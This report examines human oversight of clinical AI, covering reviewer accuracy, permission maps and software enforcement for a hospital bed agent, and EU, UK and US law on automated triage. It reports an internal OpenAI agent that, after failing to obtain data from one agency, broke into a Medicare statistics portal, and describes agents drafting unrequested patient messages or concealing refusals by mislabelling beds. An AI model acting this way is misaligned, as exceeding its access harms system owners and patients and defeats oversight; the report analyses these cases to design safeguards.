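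Hospitals could test their reviewers by occasionally planting a known error, with a safeguard to keep it from reaching a patient. The experiments above were much the same test, done outside routine care. By the rule of three, a reviewer who catches all of 30 planted errors could still be missing up to about 10% of errors like them. Real errors may also be subtler than planted ones, and reviewers who expect tests may pay more attention than usual.

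Override rates are easier to collect, but they can mislead. Suppose two reviewers each check 1,000 recommendations, 20 of which are wrong, and each rejects 50. Both have an override rate of 5%, even if one catches 18 of the errors and the other catches one. A rate close to zero could mean that the AI is excellent or that nobody is reading its output. Planting errors is a quick way to find out which.

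### Working out whether a reviewer helps

Whether review reduces errors depends on three quantities. Let *e* be the share of the AI's outputs that are wrong, *c* the share of those errors that the reviewer corrects, and *w* the share of correct outputs that the reviewer replaces with a mistake. Without review, the error rate is *e*. With review, it is:

*e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)*w*

Review therefore reduces errors only if *ec* is greater than (1 − *e*)*w*. In Chanda and colleagues' study, *e* was 12.5%, *c* was 34% and *w* was 10.4%, so review raised the error rate from 12.5% to 17.4%. With the same *c* and *w*, the physicians would have improved on any AI that was wrong more than about 24% of the time. That fits Sivaraman and colleagues' results, where the AI's advice was less than optimal in two-thirds of the decisions and the physicians improved on it considerably.

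As an AI improves, reviewers have fewer errors to catch and more correct outputs they could wrongly overrule. Clinicians might learn to overrule a better system less often, but they might also stop checking it, in which case *c*, the share of AI errors they catch, would fall too.

Errors in intensive care are not equally serious, but a simple error count weights them equally. Suppose an AI recommends an unsafe dose once in every 100 cases, and doctors respond as they did in the London simulation. Out of 1,000 recommendations, they would stop about eight of the ten unsafe doses and 287 of the 990 safe ones, or roughly 35 safe doses for each unsafe one. That is probably a good trade if the patient simply gets a reasonable dose chosen by the doctor instead, but it would be a poor one if stopping safe doses delayed urgent treatment.

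If *c* and *w* are both close to zero, the reviewer changes almost nothing and the error rate stays at *e*. Patients wait longer for the same decision, which now has a reviewer's name on it. In practice, the AI is making the decision autonomously, so the hospital should either give reviewers the time and power to disagree or hold the AI to the standard of evidence for autonomous decisions.

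## An AI agent in the hospital record: permission mapping and data minimisation

An AI agent working in a hospital's electronic records can read a chart, draft an order, message a ward and book a scan within a minute. No reviewer could properly judge every step at that speed, so the hospital has to decide in advance which steps need a person's approval and which records the agent may open.

A single approval for the whole product can't settle which of an agent's actions need human approval. Suppose an agent takes 10,000 steps a month, of which 9,900 look something up and 100 move a patient to another bed. Even if it gets 99.5% of all steps right, it makes 50 mistakes, and all 50 could be bed moves, which would make half the moves wrong. Requiring approval for every step would mean about 330 clicks a day, and staff would soon stop reading what they approved. Requiring it only for bed moves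 would mean three or four a day.

Agents still often fail at long tasks. Liu and Liu cite PhysicianBench, a set of 100 multistep tasks in electronic health records, on which the best system succeeded 46% of the time. On another benchmark, agents completed 93–100% of their tasks but scored only 32–88% for the quality of their triage. Newer models may do better, but *Clinical AI agents* (Ardic, 2026) found relatively few studies that followed agents in routine care.

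Some failures come from an agent doing more than anyone asked. *Agentic Safety and Guardrails* describes an agent that is only allowed to route messages but infers that a test result needs follow-up and drafts a message to the patient that no clinician requested. The chapter also warns that an agent may act on stale data, such as a record that was correct an hour ago but no longer is.

### The automation scope of practice and the autonomy safety case

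In health care, a scope of practice defines what members of a profession may do, such as which drugs a nurse may give without a doctor. Liu and Liu, who devised the A0–A4 scale of autonomy, adapt this idea to software with an automation scope of practice, which records what an AI system may do and under what operating conditions. A second document, the autonomy safety case, links these permissions to evidence from the particular deployment and to the remaining risks.

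A bed-management agent's scope of practice might allow it to book transport for stable patients as long as its bed data are less than five minutes old. The safety case would then need to show that the agent's bookings at this hospital had been correct and describe what could still go wrong, such as a patient deteriorating on the way.

Liu and Liu propose withholding, downgrading or suspending an action when the conditions behind its permission fail. In the transport example, the hospital could withhold permission for patients on oxygen if it had never tested the agent on such patients. It could downgrade the permission after a software update, so that a nurse confirms each booking until new evidence comes in. If the bed data stopped updating, the hospital would suspend all bookings. A hospital may also decide that an agent should never act alone, however well it performs.

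Liu and Liu's *Recoverability-Centered Trajectory Governance*, which appeared five days earlier, explains how an agent's permissions could change while it is running. The agent is always in one of four states: it acts within its full delegation, acts within narrower limits, only makes recommendations, or leaves control to a person. When a warning sign that the hospital defined in advance appears, the agent's permissions narrow automatically, because an alert changes nothing until someone reads it. A critical sign can stop the agent at once. Even if readings improve, only a person can restore its authority, for a stated scope and period.

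The safety case in that paper covers four areas:

- what the agent may do, and when its authority narrows or ends;
- a lasting record of its actions and of every task still outstanding;
- who supervises it, how quickly they must respond and who takes over if it fails;
- continuing evidence as the model, the patients and the hospital change.

The developer supplies evidence about each version of the model, but the hospital is responsible for the safety case because supervision and rescue depend on local staff. If there are more alerts than staff can handle, the hospital should give the agent less to do or add supervisors rather than silence the alerts.

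Nobody has yet shown that any of this makes patients safer. Liu and Liu call their framework conceptual and acknowledge that it might produce too many escalations or get clinicians used to approving without thinking. A hospital that has already paid for an agent would also have a conflict of interest in writing the case for trusting it.

Pan, Liu and Liu (2026) give an earlier version, with examples, in *Enhancing Physician Resilience to Generative AI*. They sort tasks into four tiers by risk, urgency, how easily someone can check the result and how much the task relies on a physician's judgement of the context. AI has the most freedom in tasks such as booking follow-up appointments under a protocol, but may only supply information, never act, when the task is choosing a chemotherapy dose or withholding urgent care. Tasks move to a stricter tier when the patient is unstable, the data are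 incomplete or an error would be hard to reverse.

### A permission map for intensive care beds

The permission map below is for a hypothetical agent that helps staff manage beds in one intensive care unit.

| Action | Data needed | May act alone? | Whose approval? | Reversible? | Permission expires | Log |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read bed status | Which beds are free, occupied or awaiting cleaning | Yes | Nobody's | Nothing to reverse | End of each shift | Time of each check |
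| Read vital signs | Last 24 hours, for patients on the unit or referred to it | Yes | Nobody's | No, a privacy breach is permanent | When the patient leaves or the referral closes | Patient, type of data, time |
| Summarise a case | Notes, results, medicines and treatment wishes for one referral | Draft only | Doctor handling the referral, before anyone uses it | Yes, until someone relies on it | When the referral closes | Sources, draft, doctor's edits |
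| Propose a ranking | Checked summaries, predicted benefit, the hospital's published rule | No | Intensive care specialist, who requests it and may reject it | Partly, as it may already have influenced the doctor | After 30 minutes, or when new results arrive | Inputs, version of the rule, ranking, final decision |
| Book a transport | Identity, route, equipment, escort | Yes, for a stable patient whose move staff have approved | Nurse in charge, for anyone on oxygen or a ventilator | Yes, until the journey starts | After one booking | Booking and the approval behind it |
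| Change a bed assignment | Both beds, infection risk, equipment | No | Nurse in charge, plus the specialist if a patient is leaving the unit | Easily in the record, often not in practice | 15 minutes after approval | Old bed, new bed, approvers |
| Refuse admission | Full clinical picture and the patient's wishes | Never | None can authorise it; the specialist decides | Often not | No permission exists | Any attempt, with an immediate alert |

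Liu and Liu distinguish between reversing an action and recovering the patient's care. Software can restore an old bed assignment in a second, but by then the patient may be on a ward and someone else may be in the bed. An irreversible action may do little harm if staff are watching and have other treatments to offer, while a reversible one can be dangerous if nobody notices it in time. A fuller permission map would therefore also state how long staff have to spot each kind of mistake.

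Banning the agent from refusing admission takes more than a row in the permission map, because the agent could keep a patient out of intensive care without recording a refusal. It could leave a free bed marked as awaiting cleaning, or close the referral as complete. To guard against this, the hospital could keep every referral open until a named doctor decides it. Liu and Liu propose a list of outstanding obligations, each with a deadline and an owner. An item stays open until someone verifies that the work is done or an authorised person cancels it and records why. The agent can't close an item just by reporting that the work is done.

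A more cautious hospital might remove even the transport permission, though staff would then have more clicking to do. *From digital servitude to AI residents* (Zhai, 2026) proposes an "AI Resident" that prepares low-risk work, with links to its sources, for a clinician to review. *Medical AI Agents for Clinical Decision Support* (Dinc and Ardic) reports that current systems mostly gather information and prepare tasks in this way.

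### Enforcing the map in software

These limits need to be in software that the agent can't alter, not only in its instructions. A language model can misread an instruction, and a document in the patient's record might contain text that the model treats as a command.

The agent first needs its own account. Sean Kelly, chief medical officer of Imprivata, which sells access-control software to hospitals, argues that every agent should have a defined identity with tightly limited permissions that staff can revoke. His employer would benefit from this, but the argument is sound. An agent that uses a doctor's login can do everything the doctor can. Nobody can tell from the log which of them acted, and the hospital can't block the agent without also blocking the doctor.

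FHIR is a common standard that divides health records into types of data, such as observations, conditions and encounters. SMART on FHIR uses these types to let a hospital limit a program's access, through grants called scopes. For example, the scope `system/Observation.rs` lets a program that runs without a logged-in user read and search observations, which include vital signs and laboratory results. Adding the letters c, u or d would let it create, update or delete them. Some servers can narrow the scope further, to vital signs alone. The program receives a temporary digital token carrying its scopes, and the server should reject any request outside them.

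The protection this system offers depends on a server without security flaws and on scopes that are already narrow, so *Agentic Safety and Guardrails* goes too far in stating that the system "physically prevents" an agent from exceeding its scope. The chapter itself points out that many suppliers request broad access to make installation easier, and it advises hospitals to negotiate for the minimum.

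Scopes are also a poor match for clinical decisions. In FHIR, a patient's bed is part of the encounter, the record of their hospital stay. An agent that may update encounters in order to change a bed could therefore also mark the stay as finished. A further check has to distinguish between the two, and an approval gate outside the model can do this. A bed change might go through it as follows:

1. The agent requests a move for a particular patient to a particular bed. It has no power to edit the record directly.
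2. The gate, a separate program, checks that the map allows this kind of request, that the patient is on the unit and that the bed data are recent.
3. The nurse in charge and, if necessary, the specialist see the request with the information behind it.
4. Their approval covers only that patient, that bed and the next 15 minutes.
5. The gate checks again that the bed is free, makes the change and logs it. If the bed has gone, the approval lapses.

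Liu and Liu add that the agent must not be able to change its own permissions, the thresholds that trigger an alarm or the evidence that a task is complete. Even then, passing the gate doesn't show that the specialist thought about a move before approving it, or that the move is wise.

Staff also need a way to stop the agent. *Agentic Safety and Guardrails* calls for hospitals to specify what pauses an agent automatically, who may pause and restart it, how the work continues in the meantime and how often staff test the pause switch. For the bed agent, the fallback could be a whiteboard and a telephone, and a rehearsal might show that nobody on the night shift knows how to manage beds that way.

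The same chapter recommends logging which agent opened which data about which patient, when, and what the agent did next. A detailed log is itself sensitive, so it should point to the data the agent used instead of copying them.

### What data protection law asks for

In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires personal data to be "adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary" for the purpose. Because the data must be adequate, a hospital also fails to meet this standard if it gives an AI agent too little information to do its job safely. A related principle limits how long an organisation may keep data that identify people.

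In the United States, the privacy rule under the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) requires hospitals and insurers to make reasonable efforts to use, disclose and request only the "minimum necessary" health information. This requirement does not apply when information is disclosed to a health care provider, or requested by one, for treatment. A hospital can therefore send a patient's whole record to a treating specialist without first working out which parts the specialist needs.

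The exemption does not cover a hospital's internal use of its records. The hospital must identify which groups of staff need which kinds of information, though its policy can give treating clinicians the full record where they need it. An agent inside the hospital's own system is therefore not clearly exempt just because its work contributes to treatment. If the hospital also uses the agent to plan staffing or check bills, those tasks are not treatment.

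Dinc and Ardic treat memory as one of the four main components of a medical agent, because it lets the system take account of a patient's earlier decisions and results. The bed agent needs this memory while a referral is open. Once the referral closes, keeping the patient's data in memory increases what a breach could expose and might lead the agent to confuse one patient with another. The hospital can delete the agent's working memory and still keep a log of what it did.

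### An ultrasound for a swollen leg

Narrow access can harm patients, as an example from Kelly illustrates. A doctor refers a patient with new swelling in one leg for an ultrasound, and an AI agent books it for the following week. The swelling comes from a deep vein thrombosis, a blood clot in the leg. Before the appointment, the clot travels to the lungs, and the patient ends up in intensive care. The case would still count as a success if the agent were judged by completed bookings.

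A nurse interviewed for *Healthcare Professionals' Perspectives on Agentic Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Work* thought that a system that coordinated the next steps automatically would relieve staff of a lot of organisational work. Pan and colleagues put protocol-based follow-up scheduling in their least restricted tier, but they still require the software to refer cases to a person when data are missing or the patient's condition changes. An agent can follow that rule only if it can detect the missing data or the change.

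The hospital could choose among several levels of access:

| What the agent can see | What it could do for this patient | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Type of scan and free appointments | Book the next routine slot | Can't tell that the case is urgent |
| The same, plus an urgency level from the doctor | Book today if the doctor marked the scan as urgent | The doctor may leave the field blank, or the patient may get worse |
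| The same, plus symptoms, recent surgery, cancer and earlier clots | Recognise a possible clot and alert someone | Exposes more data and relies on the agent's judgement |
| The whole record | The same, with more context | Exposes a great deal that has no bearing on the scan |

The second option is probably the best starting point, provided that the agent has to ask the doctor or a triage nurse about a blank field instead of treating it as routine. The hospital could give the agent the extra data in the third row only for certain referrals, such as those that mention a swollen leg or chest pain. It could also let the agent bring an appointment forward without approval but require approval to postpone one. That would make the more dangerous mistake less likely, although an agent that marked too many scans as urgent would fill the slots that urgent patients need.

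Narrow access still limits the damage when something goes wrong. If a hospital holds 200,000 patients' records and the bed agent can open only those of the 30 patients on the unit and ten referred patients, an attacker who took over the agent's account would reach 40 records. A faulty agent could also change far fewer records than one with access to the whole system.

Restricting an agent's access to the record can cause errors that are hard to notice. Suppose a hospital hides HIV treatment from an agent that drafts sedation orders. Ritonavir, used in some HIV treatment, can greatly strengthen the effect of the sedative midazolam, so a normal dose could be dangerous. The agent's search for medicines might leave out ritonavir without any sign that something is missing. The record system should therefore distinguish between "none recorded" and "you may not see this". Even the second message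 can reveal that the record contains something sensitive, so a safer design might send the draft to a pharmacist who can see everything.

### Checking for bias needs sensitive data

Hiding a patient's ethnicity or education from an agent doesn't stop it from treating groups differently, because the patient's address, insurance and past use of health care may reveal much the same information. To find out whether the agent ranks some groups lower for intensive care, someone has to compare its rankings by group. The Stockholm researchers who linked less education to more decisions against intensive care needed data on education to do so.

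But the agent and its auditors don't need the same access. A small audit team could match the agent's logged rankings to data on ethnicity, disability and education, with names replaced by codes, and publish only totals. The agent would have no access to those fields. Pan and colleagues similarly want demographic data to support checks for bias without justifying different treatment. They also want hospitals to run these checks across the whole system, since a physician seeing one case at a time is unlikely to notice a pattern.

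European law restricts the use of data on health and ethnic origin, but the AI Act includes an exception for finding and correcting bias in high-risk systems. The exception applies only if other data, such as synthetic records, would not be adequate, and it requires safeguards such as restricted access and later deletion. In the United States, a bias audit usually counts as part of running the hospital, so the minimum necessary rule applies. Both legal systems allow hospitals to check for bias, but auditors might have to justify each field they use.

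Very small groups are harder to audit. If the agent ranked only 12 patients from one minority last year, a difference in their rankings could easily be due to chance, and even coded records might identify them. Several hospitals could combine their totals, as long as they used the same version of the agent and defined the groups the same way.

### An OpenAI agent in an Australian Medicare portal

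In June 2026, an AI agent accessed a government health system without any permission. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the incident from documents tabled in the Australian parliament. OpenAI had asked an internal agent to research medical spending. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. It tried and failed to obtain non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. On 19 June, Australian time, it then broke into a portal for statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public data.

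OpenAI told the government that its review found no evidence that the agent accessed patient-level records, personal information or credentials. The review also found no sign that the agent deleted data or kept any access.

OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by 12 August, 54 days after it happened, while reviewing billions of past training and evaluation runs. The company took another 29 days to email Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at an inbox for security tips from the public. Staff first saw the email the next day. The prime minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator learned of the breach nine days after the email was sent, about three months after the breach itself.

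OpenAI was responsible for most of that delay, though the government contributed to it. OpenAI said it had wanted to finish investigating before giving a detailed account, but accepted that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner (Bot Mutiny, *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June*, 2026). Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained that disclosure took "way too long" (Kobie, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*, 2026).

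The government set up a taskforce and a rapid review. In November it announced plans for an AI safety regulator, according to ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026). Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the plans include "significant penalties". Companies would also have to report AI breaches, according to The Express Tribune's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* (2026). Dedicated legislation should follow in 2027.

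A permission map at Services Australia could not have kept the agent out, because such a map limits the accounts an organisation has issued, and the agent got in without one of those accounts. Stopping it would have required ordinary security work to find and fix the portal's weakness. Data minimisation can still reduce the harm when security fails, since a statistics server that stores only totals has no patient records to expose.

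A permission map at OpenAI might have prevented the breach if software outside the model had enforced it. The map could have limited an agent researching medical spending to reading published pages. The failed attempt at the Institute of Health and Welfare could also have triggered an automatic suspension before the agent turned to Medicare. Hospitals could apply the same rule to their own agents, because looking for another way in after a refusal is reason enough to stop an agent.

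Making OpenAI report the breach sooner would have required a rule on whom to tell and by when, separate from any list of permitted actions. If OpenAI had been obliged to alert the agency within three days of documenting the incident, its warning would have gone out by 15 August, 26 days earlier than it did. Shortening the 54 days before OpenAI documented the incident would have required live monitoring of the agent's log.

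## What the law demands of an automated triage system

Suppose a company sells a program that ranks emergency patients for intensive care by predicting how much a bed would help each one, based on their age, diagnoses, vital signs and test results. In the advisory version, which is A1 on Liu and Liu's scale, an intensive care specialist sees the ranking and decides who gets the bed. In the autonomous version, which is A3, the program assigns the bed to the top-ranked patient.

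Data protection law in the European Union and the United Kingdom would block the autonomous version unless a specific law permitted it. The United States has no such general rule, but the FDA would regulate both versions as medical devices. The advisory version is legal in all three places under conditions that depend heavily on how the doctor uses the ranking.

### High-risk with or without a doctor

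The AI Act, which the European Union (2024) adopted in June 2024, imposes extra duties on the makers and users of "high-risk" systems. Annex III lists high-risk uses, including "emergency healthcare patient triage systems". The Act allows such systems, but their makers must meet requirements on data quality, documentation, accuracy and human oversight.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) classify a system only by its intended purpose, which adding a human reviewer doesn't change. The advisory version therefore doesn't escape the high-risk category just because a doctor makes the decision. The Act exempts systems that perform narrow procedural or preparatory tasks, unless they profile people. EU law defines profiling as automated processing that evaluates personal aspects of someone, including their health, and a ranking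 by predicted benefit fits that definition.

Splitting the product into modules wouldn't help either, because the Commission would assess a module that summarises the records together with one that ranks the patients. It would treat cooperating AI agents the same way.

The law firm Osborne Clarke's *EU draft guidelines sharpen high-risk AI classification for medtech and digital health* (2026) notes that the draft gives a system that prioritises emergency department patients as an example of high-risk AI, even if the system performs no clinical assessment. Under the draft, tools for managing appointments or transcribing emergency calls are not high-risk. It is less clear whether the listing covers a program that ranks deteriorating patients on an ordinary ward.

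Such a program would probably be high-risk anyway, as a medical device. Eglovitch's *EU Commission drafts guidelines on classifying high-risk systems under the AI Act* (2026) quotes the lawyer Nils Lölfing, who explains that AI devices are high-risk if they need approval from an independent assessor. These are roughly the devices in Class IIa and above under the EU's device rules.

### What the overseer must be able to do

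Article 14 of the AI Act requires companies to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out the whole Act as it now stands. The people who oversee the triage program must be able to:

- understand what it can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions;
- stay aware of automation bias;
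- interpret its rankings correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse a ranking in any particular case;
- stop the program safely.

Article 26 requires the hospital itself to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also monitor the program, keep its logs for at least six months and tell patients that it is using the program in decisions about them.

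Public hospitals, and private ones that provide public services, must also complete a fundamental rights impact assessment before they first use the program. The assessment must describe which patients the program will affect, how it might harm them, who will oversee it and how people can complain. Under amendments made in 2026, the hospital can reuse relevant parts of its data protection impact assessment.

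Article 86 gives patients a right to an explanation, which could matter a great deal after a refusal. If a decision based on the program significantly affects someone, and they believe it has harmed their health or rights, the hospital must do more than report the score. It must clearly explain the program's role and the main elements of the decision.

None of these provisions requires a doctor to approve each ranking. Article 14 calls for oversight that suits the system's risks and autonomy, so a hospital might argue that it is enough for a specialist to monitor the autonomous version and be able to reverse its decisions, an arrangement known as human-on-the-loop. But if the program denies a patient a bed at 3 a.m. and the specialist doesn't review the decision until 7 a.m., the bed has gone and the patient may have died. Oversight of triage can hardly be effective unless it comes before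 the program assigns the bed, although Article 14 doesn't state this.

The requirement about automation bias is also weaker than it sounds. A company could give doctors a warning and a training course, but training did not reliably protect physicians from this bias in the Pakistan trial. The 2026 amendments also clarify that the Act's general duty to support staff's "AI literacy" does not require hospitals to guarantee any particular level of it.

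### When the duties begin

The rules for systems listed in Annex III were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) came into force six days earlier and postponed them.

| Type of system | When the high-risk duties apply |
|---|---|
| Listed in Annex III, such as emergency triage | 2 December 2027 |
| Medical device that needs an independent assessor's approval | 2 August 2028 |
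| Already on the market before the relevant date | Only if its design changes significantly after that date |
| Already on the market and intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 at the latest |

As of December 2026, no hospital has to comply with Article 14. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reads the new rules as covering older systems only after a substantial modification. A company that launched its triage program in November 2027 could keep supplying private hospitals for years without meeting the oversight requirements, as long as it left the design largely unchanged. Frequent software updates might end that exemption, depending on which changes regulators consider significant.

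It is unclear which of the first two dates applies to a triage program that is also a medical device. Osborne Clarke reads the draft guidelines as applying both sets of rules in parallel, which would make the date December 2027. But a passage that Eglovitch quotes could put such a program under the medical device provisions instead, which would delay the duties by eight months.

Whether a triage system counts as a use listed in Annex III could affect more than the date, because the impact assessment and the patient's right to an explanation apply to those uses and not to medical devices in general. The guidelines are a draft and would not be binding even in final form.

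The oversight requirements for medical devices might also change before they apply. The European Commission can now limit several of the Act's requirements, including Article 14, where device law already provides equivalent protection. It must specify these limits by 2 August 2027. A separate proposal from December 2025 would move the AI requirements for medical devices into device law.

### Article 22 already restricts automated decisions

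The GDPR has applied since 2018, and the AI Act leaves it in place. Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) treats this as a prohibition, so it applies even if the patient doesn't object. Losing an intensive care bed is a significant effect, so the autonomous version of the program is unlawful unless an exception covers it.

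An exception applies if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises it and provides safeguards, or if the person has given explicit consent.

Even under one of those exceptions, an automated decision may use health data only with the patient's explicit consent or for reasons of substantial public interest under a proportionate law. The grounds in the GDPR that hospitals normally rely on to use health data, such as providing care or protecting the life of someone who can't consent, aren't sufficient. Without a law that permits it, a hospital may not let software refuse an unconscious patient a bed based on their blood results, even though it may use those results to treat them.

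Consent is unlikely to work for emergency triage. Many patients are too ill to give it, and others may agree only because they fear losing the bed, which isn't free consent. A ranking also affects everyone in it. If three patients need one bed and one of them is unconscious and can't consent, a person has to decide about that patient, and therefore has to decide who gets the bed.

The remaining option is for a member state to pass a law authorising automated triage in the public interest. That law would have to give patients at least the right to obtain human intervention, express their view and challenge the decision. These safeguards suit a loan applicant better than a patient in respiratory failure. If a doctor must be available within minutes to hear a challenge, the hospital might as well ask that doctor to make the decision.

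### When a score is itself the decision

The advisory version seems to fall outside Article 22 because a doctor chooses the patient, but a CJEU judgment about credit scores makes that less certain. The judgment was the court's first interpretation of the article, according to Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023).

In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA judgment, the CJEU ruled that producing a score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract with the person. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. When she asked SCHUFA what data it held on her, it disclosed her score but not how it weighted the components, and argued that its customers made the actual decisions. A German court had found that a poor score led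 banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases.

Suppose specialists gave the bed to the program's top-ranked patient in 98% of cases. A patient's lawyer could argue that the ranking was the real decision, as the credit score was, and that the specialist's approval was a formality. If a court agreed, Article 22 would prohibit the advisory version too, unless one of the narrow exceptions for health data applied.

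The hospital would have two good replies. One is that the CJEU was concerned about a gap between two organisations. SCHUFA knew how it had calculated the score but denied making a decision, and the bank that made the decision couldn't explain the score. A hospital that runs its own program is responsible for both the ranking and the decision, so the gap is smaller. The gap would widen again if the software company kept the method secret from the hospital.

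Specialists who often agree with a triage program aren't necessarily relying on it, since careful doctors will often reach the same rankings as a good program. A court would need to know whether the specialists had examined the patients, what information they had that wasn't in the program's data, and what happened when they disagreed with its rankings. A hospital that couldn't produce one well-documented disagreement after 1,000 rankings would be in a weak position.

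### How strong the legal barrier is

OwnYourAI's *Regulating AI-Driven Triage* summarises a study of the same title on the legal obstacles to AI triage in the EU. The study cites accuracy of about 70–90% for language models and AUCs of 0.75 to 0.95 for other common models, and covers the conditions that data protection law, the AI Act and medical device rules impose.

Fully automated triage faces legal barriers. The largest is Article 22 of the GDPR, which sets no accuracy threshold, so a program with a perfect AUC would need the same legal basis as one with an AUC of 0.75.

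Of the three bodies of law, only Article 22 generally prohibits the program from acting alone. The AI Act and the device rules set conditions that an autonomous product could in principle meet, although it would be hard to prove that it allocates beds well. Better software therefore would not remove the main barrier, but a parliament could.

### "Meaningful human involvement" in the United Kingdom

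The UK kept the GDPR in its own law after leaving the EU. The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* then replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D, which took effect on 5 February 2026, according to Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*. Most automated decisions are now permitted with safeguards rather than generally prohibited. An organisation must tell people about the decision and let them comment on it, contest it and obtain human intervention.

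This change makes almost no difference to triage. Article 22B keeps the prohibition for significant decisions based even partly on health data. The exceptions are decisions made with explicit consent, and decisions that serve a substantial public interest and are either necessary for a contract or required or authorised by law. An autonomous triage system would therefore face much the same barrier in Britain as in the EU.

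The UK wording is more explicit about systems that only advise. A decision counts as solely automated "if there is no meaningful human involvement" in taking it, so one that a doctor approves without contributing anything still counts as solely automated. Anyone assessing whether the involvement is meaningful must also consider how far the decision depends on profiling, which counts against a hospital that follows a predictive ranking closely.

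The same Act sets a weaker test for the intelligence services, whose decisions count as entirely automated only if the process gives no person an "opportunity" to accept, reject or influence them. Parliament chose different words for hospitals and other organisations, which suggests that an opportunity to step in isn't enough to meet the ordinary test. If the triage program assigned the bed after ten minutes unless a specialist objected, it would pass the intelligence services' test but probably fail the ordinary one whenever the specialist didn't look.

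The Act doesn't define "meaningful". LOTI's *Humans in the lead* (2026), from a London body that advises councils on technology, calls for review that is timely, competent and more than token. Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment* gives employers a more practical test that would also suit a hospital. The reviewer must be able to influence the decision before it takes effect and have the authority to change it.

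The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law, published *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026) as draft guidance in March. The final version is due later in the year, with a statutory code to follow, according to Edwin Coe's *AI and recruitment*. The ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) reports evidence that organisations apply the idea inconsistently.

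With Parliament's approval, ministers may also declare that particular kinds of case do or do not count as having meaningful human involvement. A government could use this power to rule out five-second approvals or, in a winter with too few intensive care staff, to declare that a quick look at the ranking is enough.

### In the United States, urgency makes the advice a device

American law approaches the program as a product. In 2016, Congress excluded some decision-support software from the definition of a medical device, which frees it from FDA device regulation. The software must meet all four of these criteria:

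1. It doesn't analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from tests or monitors.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information.
3. It supports a health professional's decision or makes recommendations, without replacing or directing their judgement.
4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

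The advisory triage program would fail the fourth criterion. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains that software for critical, time-sensitive decisions can't meet this criterion because a clinician is unlikely to have time to review the basis for the recommendation, and that automation bias increases when people must act urgently. The program would also fail the first criterion if it analysed continuous readings from a bedside monitor, and arguably the third if it simply showed the doctor which patient to admit.

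The guidance includes several examples close to intensive care triage:

| Software | FDA's position |
|---|---|
| Estimates the risk of death 90 days and one year after a lung transplant, to help with planning | Does not intend to enforce device requirements |
| Predicts death in hospital from near-real-time measurements, to guide immediate escalation | Regulates it as a device |
| Indicates whether to transfer a stroke patient to a major stroke centre | Regulates it as a device |
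| Uses hourly oxygen and heart-rate readings to warn that a patient is deteriorating | Regulates it as a device |

The stroke example is the closest, because that software also uses a patient's details to indicate where they should receive urgent treatment.

Covington's *5 key takeaways from FDA's revised clinical decision support (CDS) software guidance* (2026) points out that the FDA's earlier guidance dealt with urgency under the third criterion. The January 2026 version moved it to the fourth without changing the overall approach, and did not define "time-critical". A company might therefore market its program as a tool for planning each morning which patients could leave intensive care, even if doctors were likely to consult it at night when they needed a bed. The guidance isn't binding, but a company that relied on a generous reading of it would risk enforcement.

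The FDA assumes that a hurried reviewer may miss the software's mistakes, so it regulates the software. The AI Act addresses the same weakness by requiring the company and the hospital to support the reviewer.

### What authorisation the autonomous version would need

The FDA has no separate route to market for autonomous systems, so a company would have to use one of the ordinary ones. The quickest, 510(k) clearance, requires a similar device already legally on sale, and no autonomous system for allocating intensive care beds appears to exist. The De Novo route, which IDx-DR took in 2018, is for new kinds of device with low or moderate risk. Premarket approval is for the highest-risk devices and requires the strongest evidence.

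The FDA would probably require premarket approval, because wrongly refusing a patient care can be fatal. The company would then have to show that the program was safe and effective, perhaps in a trial comparing hospitals that used it with hospitals where doctors decided. The company would first have to choose whether to measure success by lives saved or by years of life saved.

Even with FDA authorisation, an automated triage system would be subject to state rules on who may practise medicine. Utah had to waive its rules before its prescribing pilots could begin. California's SB 1120 and Medicare's WISeR programme require a clinician to make certain decisions to deny coverage, but neither governs whether a patient gets a hospital bed.

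### A reviewer who only clicks

In a hypothetical case, a hospital buys the advisory version and asks its night specialist to confirm each ranking. She is qualified, has completed a course on automation bias and has the power to choose a different patient. She also covers three units. Confirming takes one click, while overriding requires a written explanation and a call to a manager. In a year, she and her colleagues confirm 1,196 of 1,200 rankings, typically in about five seconds each.

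| Rule | What it requires | Could this hospital pass? |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Overseers who can understand, override and stop the system, with training, authority and support | Probably on paper, though an inspector could question the support |
| GDPR, Article 22 | A decision not based solely on automated processing | Perhaps, unless a court applies the SCHUFA reasoning within a hospital |
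| UK GDPR, Article 22A | Meaningful human involvement in taking the decision | Probably not, if someone examines the logs |
| US device law, fourth criterion | Software that lets a professional review the basis for its advice | Not for urgent triage, but possibly for less urgent software |

The American criterion is the easiest to satisfy without achieving its purpose, at least for software that isn't used for urgent decisions. It concerns what the software enables a professional to do, so a company can meet it by providing a clear explanation, even if nobody reads it.

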